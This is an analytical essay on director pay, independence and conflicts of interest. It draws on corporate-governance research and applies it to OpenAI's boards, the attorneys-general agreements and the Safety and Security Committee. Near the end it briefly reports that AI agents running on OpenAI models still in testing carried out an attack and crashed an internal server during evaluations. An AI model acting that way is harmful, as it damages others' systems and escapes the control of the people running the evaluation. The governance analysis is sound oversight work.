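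The third possibility is that fees of this size hardly matter because other ties and pressures are much stronger. The trial produced the most evidence for this view. Zilis had children with Musk, and Brockman had his stake and his long alliance with Altman. Toner faced pressure over her board seat after she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safety measures. Field and Lopatto reported that Altman told Sutskever another director thought Toner should resign, but that director denied having said so.

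Knowing about directors' ties helps to identify which decisions to watch, but their votes would have been hard to predict from those ties. Sutskever, a co-founder with a huge stake, helped to remove Altman. Zilis was close to Musk, yet she approved the Microsoft deal that he later called the theft of a charity.

Directors' pay had even less to do with the reversal. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run OpenAI without its employees, who could leave for Microsoft. Directors paid $300,000 a year would have faced the same threat of mass resignations. Many employees also had a financial interest in OpenAI's survival. Josh Achiam, now its chief futurist, testified to a stake worth more than $50 million, and he had already sold shares for more than $10 million, according to Lopatto and Field (2026).

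The directors who joined afterwards knew that most of those who had voted against Altman had lost their seats, so they had a reason to avoid confronting him whatever OpenAI paid them. Kolter's evidence suggests that the new board could still delay a release, but asking for more time challenges a chief executive far less than voting to dismiss him.

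## What studies of other companies say about pay and independence

Economists have studied outside directors at thousands of listed companies, where pay, appointments and share prices are public. They have fairly good evidence that oversight depends on who was running the company when a director joined, and on how much the director can find out. Their evidence on directors' pay is weaker, and very little of the research measures safety.

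### What an objection could cost a director

A director who objects to the chief executive's plans risks losing future fees and lowering the value of any shares they hold. A simple model adds up the two losses:

expected cost = (chance of losing the seat × yearly fee × years left) + (expected fall in share price × value of shares)

Suppose a director earns $140,000 a year in cash, owns no shares and would otherwise stay for five more years. If objecting adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing the seat, its expected cost is 0.2 × $140,000 × 5 = $140,000. A second director has the same fee, tenure and risk but also holds $10 million in shares, and objecting would lower their value by an expected 5%, or $500,000. This director's expected cost is $640,000.

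The fee is the amount four OpenAI directors received in 2024, and the other numbers are illustrative. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of losing the seat.

| Added chance of losing the seat | Cash only | Cash and $10 million in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $35,000 | $535,000 |
| 20% | $140,000 | $640,000 |
| 75% | $525,000 | $1,025,000 |

The 75% chance matches what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats. But in this example, the fees matter more than the shares only if the added chance of losing the seat is above 71%.

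A director can protect their fees by staying quiet while a colleague objects to a release. But owning shares gives them a reason to vote for the release, because the share price falls no matter who blocks it.

Owning shares can also give a director a reason to be cautious. Suppose the release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would halve the share price. Blocking it avoids an expected loss of 1%, so the net fall is 4% instead of 5%, and the shares add $400,000 to the cost of objecting instead of $500,000.

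The model leaves out reputation and concern for the mission because neither has an obvious dollar value. Reputation could make objecting more or less attractive, since some companies want directors who challenge management and others avoid them. Concern for the mission makes objecting more attractive, and a director who cares enough may accept a loss of $640,000. The model also assumes a dollar matters equally to everyone, which is clearly wrong when one director is a professor and another runs a bank.

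### Ordinary risks to a director's seat and wealth

Outside directors rarely lose their seats. In *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, Yermack (2002) followed 734 outside directors who joined Fortune 500 boards between 1994 and 1996. About 4.6% left per year in their first five years. When a company's shares did worse than the market by a typical margin (one standard deviation), a director's chance of leaving rose by less than one percentage point.

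Directors were 3.3 percentage points more likely to leave in the year the chief executive left, and 2 points more likely in later years. In the model above, the 3.3-point increase would cost the cash-only director about $23,000. But Yermack couldn't tell which directors were pushed out and which chose to go, and had no record of who had objected to anything. The figures describe ordinary turnover, so they probably understate the risk to a director who openly fights the chief executive.

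Shares mattered much more to these directors' wealth. The median director held $21,000 of the company's stock soon after joining and $375,000 by the fifth year. A few did far better, including Michael Miles, who joined Dell's board in 1995, took his cash retainer in stock options, and made more than $56 million from his director's pay in five years. An early director of a fast-growing AI developer could plausibly see similar gains.

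In the version published in 2004, Yermack combined the incentives from pay, keeping the seat and winning seats on other boards. A typical change in company performance altered a director's wealth by about $285,000, roughly four times the average yearly retainer in the sample. This figure measures how much directors gain when shareholders gain, but not whether the money improved their oversight.

Evidence on reputation is mixed. Yermack estimated that directors whose company beat the market by a typical margin for two years gained an extra 0.2 board seats on average. A seat was then worth perhaps $1 million over its lifetime. In a summary published by UNSW (2013), Ronald Masulis concluded that directors care more about their reputation than about keeping prestigious seats.

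Ertimur and Maber studied the 2006–2007 scandal over companies that had backdated executives' stock options to make them more valuable. Members of the compensation committees responsible lost shareholder votes and board seats at those companies, but the companies' directors suffered no similar penalties on their other boards. If the same is true at AI developers, a director who fails to stop a dangerous release might keep all their other board seats.

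### Fees, attendance and cronyism

Small fees can change what directors do, even when they are rich. In *Do directors perform for pay?*, Adams and Ferreira (2008) used attendance records from listed companies for 1996–2003, when many boards still paid for each meeting. Directors were less likely to have attendance problems where the meeting fee was higher, although the average fee was only about $1,000. An earlier version of the paper (2005) found the same pattern in two separate data sets.

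Companies set their own fees, so the link between fees and attendance may partly reflect other differences between boards. Attending a meeting is also much easier than objecting in one. Still, the result weakens the argument that $140,000 can't affect wealthy people, and it gives some support to the idea that an unpaid board will put in less time.

High pay may be a sign of a board that is too comfortable. Brick, Palmon and Wald (2005), in *CEO Compensation, Director Compensation, and Firm Performance*, studied pay data from 1992 to 2001 for between 1,163 and 1,441 companies, depending on the test. They predicted each company's director pay from its size, research spending, risk and other features, and called anything above the prediction excess pay.

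Brick and colleagues found that companies that overpaid their directors also tended to overpay their chief executives. An extra 10% for directors went with about 2% extra for the chief executive. In one of their main estimates, excess director pay of 10% also went with returns about 1 percentage point lower over the following year, or about 0.6 points lower when returns were adjusted for risk in a different way. They read this as evidence of cronyism, in which directors and executives are generous to each other at shareholders' expense.

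The extra pay averaged only $6,723 per director, far too little to lower a large company's value by 1% directly. It is more likely a symptom of weak oversight, in which case cutting the fee wouldn't improve the board's oversight. The paper reports the link between directors' and chief executives' pay as a correlation, not a causal effect. Its test is also hard to apply to OpenAI, because Altman's salary was lower than most of the directors' fees and a normal fee is hard to determine.

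### Whether shares make directors better monitors

Newer research is more favourable to paying directors in shares. *Skin in the Game* (Tan, 2025) summarises a study of American companies from 2008 to 2021, with 5,026 yearly observations. Tan and three co-authors measured crash risk, a company's tendency to suffer sudden, extreme falls in its share price. Crash risk was 26–28% lower when the proportion of outside directors' pay made up of equity was one standard deviation higher.

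The researchers found that companies whose directors held shares were less likely to restate their accounts because of fraud, and seemed to release bad news sooner. They had considered the possibility that these directors would instead help managers hide bad news to protect the share price. The finding is relevant to AI developers, whose managers may also be tempted to delay bad news.

To test whether equity pay was the cause, Tan's team used a 2012 Delaware ruling that tightened court scrutiny of directors' pay. They compared companies incorporated in Delaware with those incorporated elsewhere, before and after the ruling. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that both groups share. Delaware companies raised directors' equity pay after the ruling, and their crash risk fell more than that of the other companies.

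However, research by Fang and Huang, cited in *Paying for Failure* (Dasgupta, Shao and Xia, 2025), seems to contradict the first step. It found that Delaware companies cut directors' equity pay, relative to other companies, after a series of rulings that included the one from 2012. Both results might be right if one team measured equity as a share of pay and the other measured its amount, or if they covered different years. But if the 2012 ruling reduced equity pay, it isn't evidence that more equity pay prevents crashes.

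*Board Equity Ownership and Its Impact on Corporate Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) associates larger and longer-lasting total shareholdings by directors with higher five-year returns, lower volatility and more investment in innovation. But good performance could easily be the cause of these holdings, because a director's stake grows in value when the share price rises, and directors have less reason to sell shares in a company that is doing well.

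All these measures of success come from the company's accounts or its share price, so the research mostly shows whether owning shares makes directors better at serving shareholders. At a public benefit corporation, the harder question is what directors do when shareholders and the public want different things.

### Directors who joined under the current chief executive

It is difficult to tell whether independent directors improve a company, because companies often add them after things have gone wrong. A simple comparison might make independent boards look worse than they are. Several researchers have got around this problem by using stock exchange rules that followed the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Some companies already had one, while others had to add independent directors whether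 or not their business was in trouble.

In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested whether independent directors remain tough on a chief executive who was in charge when they joined. They counted directors who joined after the chief executive took office as "co-opted". In their sample of S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, 47% of the average board was co-opted.

Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor share returns. When the proportion of co-opted directors was one standard deviation (32 percentage points) above average, this link was about two-thirds weaker and the chief executive's pay was about 7% higher. The proportion of conventionally independent directors made little difference to either outcome, and co-opted directors were weak monitors even when they counted as independent.

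The 2002 rules allowed a stronger test. Companies with too few independent directors had to add new ones, who necessarily joined under the sitting chief executive, so the rules made these boards both more independent and more co-opted. Using this change, Coles and colleagues again found that co-option raised chief executives' pay. The effect on dismissals was in the same direction but only weakly significant. Their measure of dismissal was also rough, because they counted any chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed.

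By this measure, OpenAI's board was highly co-opted at the end of 2024. Seven of its nine directors (78%) had joined since Altman became chief executive in 2019, a share about one standard deviation above the study's average. D'Angelo was the only outside director who had joined before then. Altman didn't choose the new directors alone, but he had made his return conditional on having a board that would work with him.

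The measure works less well at Anthropic. Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began, so every outside director counts as co-opted, including the three the Long-Term Benefit Trust had elected by October 2026. Coles and colleagues used the joining date as a stand-in for the chief executive's influence over appointments. The Trust exists to limit that influence, and we can't judge from their results how well it does so.

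### Friendships and other commitments

Social ties give a director another reason to be lenient with the chief executive. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) studied the 100 largest American companies from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two had at least two things in common, such as a university, military service, home region, academic subject or industry. One thing in common plus a mutual connection also counted.

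Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors by the conventional definition, but only 62% did when they also excluded directors with social ties to the chief executive. At Cardinal Health in 2000, for example, ten of the 13 directors were conventionally independent, but only five of them had no social ties to the chief executive.

Boards with a majority of directors who passed both tests paid the chief executive about $3.3 million less a year, when average pay was $12.8 million. They also linked pay and dismissals more closely to performance. The study has no outside event like the 2002 rules to separate cause from effect, and two people from the same region and industry may never have met. But the result is consistent with the Delaware court's reasoning in *Oracle* that people care about more than money. It also suggests that independence tests limited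 to payments and family jobs miss important social ties.

Busy directors may be a problem too. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) reports that companies were less profitable when most of their outside directors sat on three or more boards. Boards with a majority of independent but busy directors were no more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance than boards dominated by insiders. Many outside directors of AI developers have a demanding main job, such as running a bank or a drug company. The study counted only board seats, but a full-time chief executive could easily have less spare time than a retired person with three directorships.

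Some evidence on conventional independence is encouraging. University of Surrey researchers found that companies with a higher proportion of independent directors were quicker to correct pay arrangements that could encourage excessive risk, according to Epsom and Ewell Times' *Surrey research* (2026). They studied pensions and deferred pay, which can make chief executives more cautious because part of their wealth depends on the company's survival. Independent directors may find it easier to adjust a chief executive's pay formula than to dismiss the executive.

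### What outside directors can find out

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) also used the rules that forced some companies to add outside directors. It found that company performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where this was hard. This may explain why many earlier studies found no effect from independent boards, since the gains and losses cancel out on average.

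In their 2007 draft, Duchin and colleagues studied 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. They measured how hard it was for outsiders to get information about a company by how many financial analysts followed it, how wrong the analysts' profit forecasts were and how much the analysts disagreed. An increase of one standard deviation in outside directors lowered return on assets by 2.2 percentage points at companies where information was hard to get and raised it by 1.6 points at the others. These effects are large, though the published estimates may differ from the draft's.

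Information about the safety of frontier models is often hard for outsiders to get. Employees run most of the tests, the results can be hard to interpret, and a director needs to know what to ask. Toner, for example, learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter. The finding therefore suggests that adding distinguished outsiders to an AI developer's board could do little good, or some harm, if they can't check what managers tell them.

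This measure of information costs could be low for a company whose safety risks are hard to judge, though. Dozens of analysts follow Alphabet and can forecast its profits reasonably well, but their forecasts don't help its directors judge a dangerous-capability test at Google DeepMind.

How hard it is for directors to get information can also change. Armstrong's *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* concluded that companies can adjust how open they are to suit their board's needs. An AI developer's directors could ask for outside tests, staff of their own, or direct access to safety researchers.

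Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives ended up with closer ties to their fellow executives, partly through new appointments. Those ties could leave directors without the insiders most likely to warn them. OpenAI's board acted in 2023 only after Sutskever, a senior insider, brought it his evidence. The closer ties were also associated with better operating performance at companies where outsiders struggled to get information.

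*The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* says the academic evidence is inconclusive on whether mandatory independence made boards more effective. That seems fair for the average company. The finding that an independent director's value depends on access to information is more useful, because a board can improve that access.

### Paid and unpaid nonprofit boards

Good evidence comparing paid and unpaid nonprofit boards is hard to find. GRF CPAs' *To Compensate or Not to Compensate Nonprofit Board Members*, guidance from an accounting firm, says there doesn't seem to be any concrete evidence that paid boards are more effective. BoardSource's *Board Member Compensation* gives sensible arguments for paying, including better attendance and a wider choice of candidates who can afford to serve. But nobody seems to have tested these arguments in a study that separates the effect of pay from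 other differences between nonprofits that pay their boards and those that don't.

Board pay is more common at large grant-making foundations than at ordinary charities. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Board Compensation* describes a 2004 survey in which 58% of independent foundations paid at least some board members. Among those with more than $500 million, more than 83% did. Median pay was $15,000. OpenAI's $140,000 was more than five times that, even after adjusting for inflation, although its directors oversaw a very large business.

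There is better evidence on how nonprofit boards handle conflicts of interest. In 2013, New York introduced rules that kept nonprofit chief executives out of the room while boards discussed or voted on the executives' pay. Babenko and two colleagues (2021) used tax returns from more than 14,700 nonprofits, 1,698 of them in New York, and found that the New York chief executives earned less than they would have without the rules.

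Generocity (2021) reported that the researchers also compared chief executives with other executives at the same nonprofits, whom the rules didn't affect. Chief executives worked about 2% more hours and were no more likely to leave. This design supports a causal claim because the state imposed the rules on good and bad boards alike. The results suggest that a simple procedural change can make a nonprofit board tougher without changing its directors' pay. They don't show what happens when directors set their own fees, because the directors can't all be absent from that decision.

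### From shareholder value to public harm

The findings about appointments and information probably apply to AI developers better than the findings about equity pay, because researchers mostly measured the benefits of equity pay by how shareholders fared. A director who feels loyal to the chief executive, or depends on managers for information, will struggle to protect either shareholders or the public.

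Coles and colleagues studied whether boards dismiss chief executives after poor share returns. A safety-minded board might need to dismiss one whose company is booming, as OpenAI was in November 2023. The study doesn't show which directors would do that, and a board that is quick to dismiss a chief executive over low returns could be less willing to accept a costly delay.

Director pay has also risen since the older studies, so directors now have more to lose. The directors in Yermack's study received an average retainer of about $69,000. Average director pay at US-listed companies rose from $189,000 in 2000 to $456,000 in 2020, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Most large listed companies have no single controlling shareholder, so average turnover is weak evidence of the risk of opposing Zuckerberg at Meta or Musk at SpaceX.

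Banks are a partial comparison, because their failures hurt people who own no shares in them. Bhagat and Bolton (2019) found that banks whose directors owned more stock performed better and took less risk, both before and during the 2008 financial crisis. This is mildly reassuring about directors owning equity, but a failing bank usually wipes out its own shareholders, while an AI model could seriously harm others while its developer loses much less.

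Dasgupta and colleagues come closest to measuring public harm. They studied 362 major environmental enforcement cases between 2000 and 2021. They compared the companies involved with others that had no such case, over the three years before and after each case. Outside directors' average pay fell at the companies that broke the rules. Emissions of toxic chemicals then fell at those companies and at others that shared a director with them.

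The pay cuts may not have caused the cleaner production. A company that has just paid a large fine has other reasons to pollute less, and a connected company in the same industry may fear being fined next. Still, the study shows that boards can respond to harm outside the company, and that such harm can affect directors' pay. That response depended on a regulator that measured emissions and imposed fines. There is no equally simple public measure of the harm AI developers cause or risk.

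The pattern differed when a particular committee was responsible. After accounting scandals, only members of the audit and nominating committees took pay cuts. If AI developers behaved the same way, members of a safety committee would lose more pay than other directors after a serious safety failure. That could make them more careful, or discourage good candidates from joining the committee.

One study of 152 cyberattacks found that directors' pay didn't change significantly afterward, perhaps because shareholders saw the company as a victim. This could also apply to AI developers, since someone who steals or misuses a dangerous model is an outside attacker too. But the study counted a cyberattack as major if it affected more than one person, so many of the cases may have been too small for any board to worry about, unlike the theft of a frontier model.

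## OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general and its directors' outside interests

Five of the eight outside directors on OpenAI Group's board have business ties to OpenAI or its market, but OpenAI can still count all five as independent. In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that most of the Group's directors would be independent, though the agreements let the Group's board decide who qualifies.

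### The 2019 limit on directors' stakes

OpenAI used to judge its directors partly by whether they had a financial stake in the business. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of directors could hold such a stake at any one time. Those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as how much to pay out to investors and employees.

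By November 2023, it was debatable whether the board still complied. Two of its six directors, Brockman and Sutskever, presumably held stakes. Altman's indirect interest through Y Combinator would have made three, which is half the board rather than a minority. OpenAI apparently didn't count that interest. That year, it wrote on its website that its independent directors owned no equity and that Altman's only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment.

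Sutskever still voted on whether to dismiss Altman. The board presumably didn't see the dismissal as a conflict between investors and the mission, though many investors would have disagreed. The 2019 rule also covered only stakes in OpenAI, so it didn't affect a director who ran one of OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI's restructuring could have left it with no commitment to director independence. Its December 2024 proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control and did not mention an independent majority on the new company's board, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Delaware law doesn't require a public benefit corporation to have an independent majority. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit would keep control after all, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the remaining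 terms over the next five months.

### What OpenAI promised about its directors

The attorneys general had a say because states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware set out its terms in a Statement of No Objection. California's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Four of them directly concern who sits on the boards and how they work:

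- A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent.
- The Group must have an audit and risk committee, a compensation committee, and a nominating and governance committee, each made up entirely of independent directors.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each.
- Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must serve only on the Foundation's board.

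California's memorandum defines independent directors as people who are not employees or managers and who have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". Read literally, this is stricter than Nasdaq's general test, which disqualifies directors whose relationships would interfere with their judgement, because a very wide range of ties could compromise someone. But the memorandum lists no disqualifying ties, sets no dollar limits, and leaves the Group's board to decide who is independent.

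The new definition is broader and vaguer than the 2019 rule. It can cover customers, suppliers and friendships, which the old rule missed. But it doesn't bar directors from owning shares in OpenAI Group, and the memorandum sets no limit on what OpenAI can pay directors. A director with a large shareholding could count as independent if the other directors saw no problem.

Under the 2019 rule, directors with a stake couldn't vote on certain questions. Under the agreements they can vote, but on safety and security the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Compliance with the new rule is harder to check. Share ownership is on record, but a director who votes for a risky release can always give a reason based on the mission, and an outsider would struggle to show that the share price had mattered.

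The yearly training might help a little. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so a company employee will help teach directors when to put the nonprofit first.

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum doesn't specify a penalty for breaking it.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

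The SSC reviews safety and security practices across OpenAI, including how it develops and releases models. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

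It is less clear what these powers cover in practice. The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract. OpenAI also hadn't explained which decisions it treats as matters of "safety and security". The coalition wanted to know, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

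The Hugging Face attack illustrates why the scope of the committee's authority matters. The agents involved were running on models that OpenAI was still testing, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. The committee's authority over development might have, if it includes pausing tests or training.

The committee would have had some chances to step in. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to an evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier problems. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

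Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation the staff, models and research that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If it has none, that is probably because its board hasn't used its power to insist on them.

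Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, may see the Foundation's role differently. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant only that the company does the technical work. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

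### Why it matters that the boards overlap

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation controls the company mainly by appointing and removing the Group's directors, so these nine are largely supervising themselves. To remove a Group director, the other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, would need the votes of four of the nine for a majority of the full Foundation board.

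The nine must advance the mission as Foundation directors, but as Group directors they must balance it against shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. Many decisions affect safety without being presented as safety decisions. For example, a vote on next year's revenue target could determine how much pressure staff are under to release a model, but a director might reasonably treat it as an ordinary business question.

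In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain argued that the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards were mainly loyal to the company. It doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart.

OpenAI says it wanted the same people on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure its mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors on both boards learn things about the business that a separate Foundation board would have to ask for, and research on outside directors suggests that access to information matters a lot.

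But OpenAI already provides the information to one Foundation director without a second seat. Under the memorandum, the SSC's chair, Kolter, can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive. He can therefore follow the business without owing any duty to its shareholders. OpenAI could offer more Foundation directors the same arrangement.

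The same few people may also hold a majority on the SSC, because only its chair has to stay off the Group's board. In September 2024, OpenAI named the members as Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, and the last three serve on both boards. If they are still members alongside Christiano, they hold three of the committee's five seats. When they act as committee members, they may consider only the mission, but they return to their other role at the next Group board meeting.

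OpenAI Group's shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although they can't remove more than a third of the board this way in any 12 months. The Foundation owned 26% of the Group at the time of the restructuring. If every share were voted and the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. That would be very hard, but it gets easier as the Foundation's percentage falls.

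Even directors who serve only on the Foundation's board oversee an organisation that benefits when the Group grows. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a 10% fall in the Group's value would cost the Foundation almost $20 billion that it could have spent on grants. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The coalition worries that these financial interests could bias the committee's decisions towards speed.

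This incentive is weaker than a personal shareholding, because the money would go to charity. But it could still persuade a director who would be ashamed to vote for a release to enrich themselves, since they might feel much better about voting for one to fund medical research.

### Whether Paul Christiano's appointment met the requirement

The Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Christiano was joining its board and the SSC, seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation's announcement contradicts this.

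The two states worded the requirement differently. Delaware's summary calls for at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't serve on the Group's board. Kolter and Christiano clearly satisfy that. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) in addition to the chair. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano wouldn't count, and OpenAI should have moved one of its existing directors off the Group's board. OpenAI itself once described the plan this way, writing that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

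The more natural reading may be that the person only has to be a director when the deadline arrives. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum. The review was meant to find failures, so its acceptance is fairly good evidence, and the requirement was probably met.

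Before July 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors (88%) sat on both boards. OpenAI then added two people to both boards and one to the Foundation's alone, so the proportion only fell to 82%. If it had instead kept one existing director on the Foundation's board alone and made no other changes, the proportion would have fallen to 75%.

The Foundation's announcement didn't mention Christiano's pay. Its one conflict-of-interest term concerned his position as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation said he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the government's work from his role at OpenAI, but the term doesn't cover when he would have to step aside at OpenAI.

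Christiano disclosed further details in comments under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a version of his announcement on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he had no OpenAI equity. He had worked at the company from 2017 to 2021 and had signed its standard exit agreement. One commenter feared that the agreement, which reportedly restricted criticism of the company, might discourage him from speaking out. Christiano disagreed with the legal and practical analysis that another commenter had cited.

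Christiano's stated views give him a strong non-financial reason to challenge management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

Joining a board can make someone more guarded in public, even if they earn nothing from the company's success. Some LessWrong commenters thought Christiano had softened his public tone because he was now a director, while another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. He may have more influence in private as a result, but outsiders will find it harder to learn what he thinks of OpenAI's decisions.

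### Directors' business ties

The main ties of the five outside directors are below, based on Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report and *OpenAI Report Card*.

| Director | Company | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models and is one of its "Frontier Partners" |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, and D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, which supplies OpenAI |
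| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners, part of BlackRock | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Nubank is an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | BNY is an OpenAI customer |

The customers differ in how much they need OpenAI. Taylor's position is the most delicate because Sierra's product is built on models like OpenAI's. Higher prices or restricted access could hurt Sierra, so Taylor has a reason to stay on good terms with the OpenAI executives he oversees. Quora is in a similar position, though Poe also offers other developers' models. Nubank and BNY are large financial companies that would survive a change of AI supplier, so their ties seem less likely to affect a vote.

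D'Angelo's stake in the chip company Cerebras is a more direct conflict. A customer's chief executive usually wants OpenAI to charge less, but a shareholder in a supplier gains when OpenAI buys more from that supplier. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements, when D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman all held personal stakes in Cerebras.

*OpenAI Report Card* describes this as part of a pattern of self-dealing. How fair that is depends on the size of D'Angelo's stake, whether OpenAI paid a reasonable price, and whether the directors with shares recused themselves when the board considered the contract. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian civic groups, asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate.

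Ogunlesi's outside interest is in the market for AI computing power, not necessarily in OpenAI. A fund that builds data centres depends on AI developers continuing to buy computing power, so slower AI development would probably hurt its returns whichever company rented the space. Microsoft, which owned roughly 27% of OpenAI Group at the restructuring, is also a partner in the fund. When Ogunlesi joined in January 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen took it as a sign that the nonprofit saw profit as its main mission. One appointment seems too little evidence for that, since OpenAI plausibly wanted someone who understood how to finance data centres.

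Not For Private Gain listed no commercial tie for Kolter, but he co-founded Gray Swan AI, a start-up that tests and secures AI models. AI developers are the natural customers for such a company, so it would be useful to know whether OpenAI pays it and whether Kolter recuses himself if the SSC relies on its tests.

Altman can't count as an independent director because he works for OpenAI, but his outside interests are still a matter for the other directors to judge. He holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that have done business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. His holdings include a stake of roughly $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that was in talks to sell OpenAI electricity. A committee of the US House of Representatives is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine his dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.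 Outside directors who have their own business with OpenAI may find it awkward to be strict about Altman's outside interests.

OpenAI has not treated its directors' ties as disqualifying. After the restructuring, its website listed Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi among the Foundation's independent directors. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict of interest policy, so outsiders can't tell when directors with these ties must recuse themselves.

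OpenAI promised that a majority of OpenAI Group's nine directors would be independent, which requires at least five. Without Altman and the five people in the table, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman remain, so the Group's board must accept at least two of those in the table as independent despite their ties. It would also need them to avoid putting the same three people on all three required committees.

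A reasonable board could do that. Vélez and Vince, for instance, might well qualify as independent under any sensible standard if their companies spend modestly on AI. But the Group's directors have an interest in how the definition is read, because a strict reading would put OpenAI in breach of its agreements.

### The coalition's findings in September 2026

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed that it was compliant on eight more. It rated three as potentially noncompliant and one as partially compliant, and considered the evidence on the other three incomplete. These are its ratings for the commitments that matter most for directors:

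| Commitment | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Group's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| The SSC has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | The committee still exists, but the contract isn't public |
| The SSC can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
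| The Group gives the Foundation enough staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No visible staff for oversight |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | OpenAI had not yet appointed Christiano |
| Most of the Group's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' business ties |
| Three committees consist only of independent directors | Uncertain | No public confirmation that they exist |
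| Directors on both boards take yearly training | Presumed compliant | No public confirmation, and none expected |

The coalition opposed the restructuring, and "potentially noncompliant" is the coalition's label, not a legal finding. The report is most useful as a list of what outsiders couldn't check. "Presumed compliant" often means only that nobody had seen evidence of a breach, so the eight presumptions provide little evidence of whether OpenAI complied.

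The coalition's case is weakest on the duty to consider only the mission. A serious accident can happen even if every director fulfills that duty, and the coalition didn't know whether any director had taken part in the decisions that led to the attack. The incident is better evidence that managers failed to contain their models than that directors gave weight to profit.

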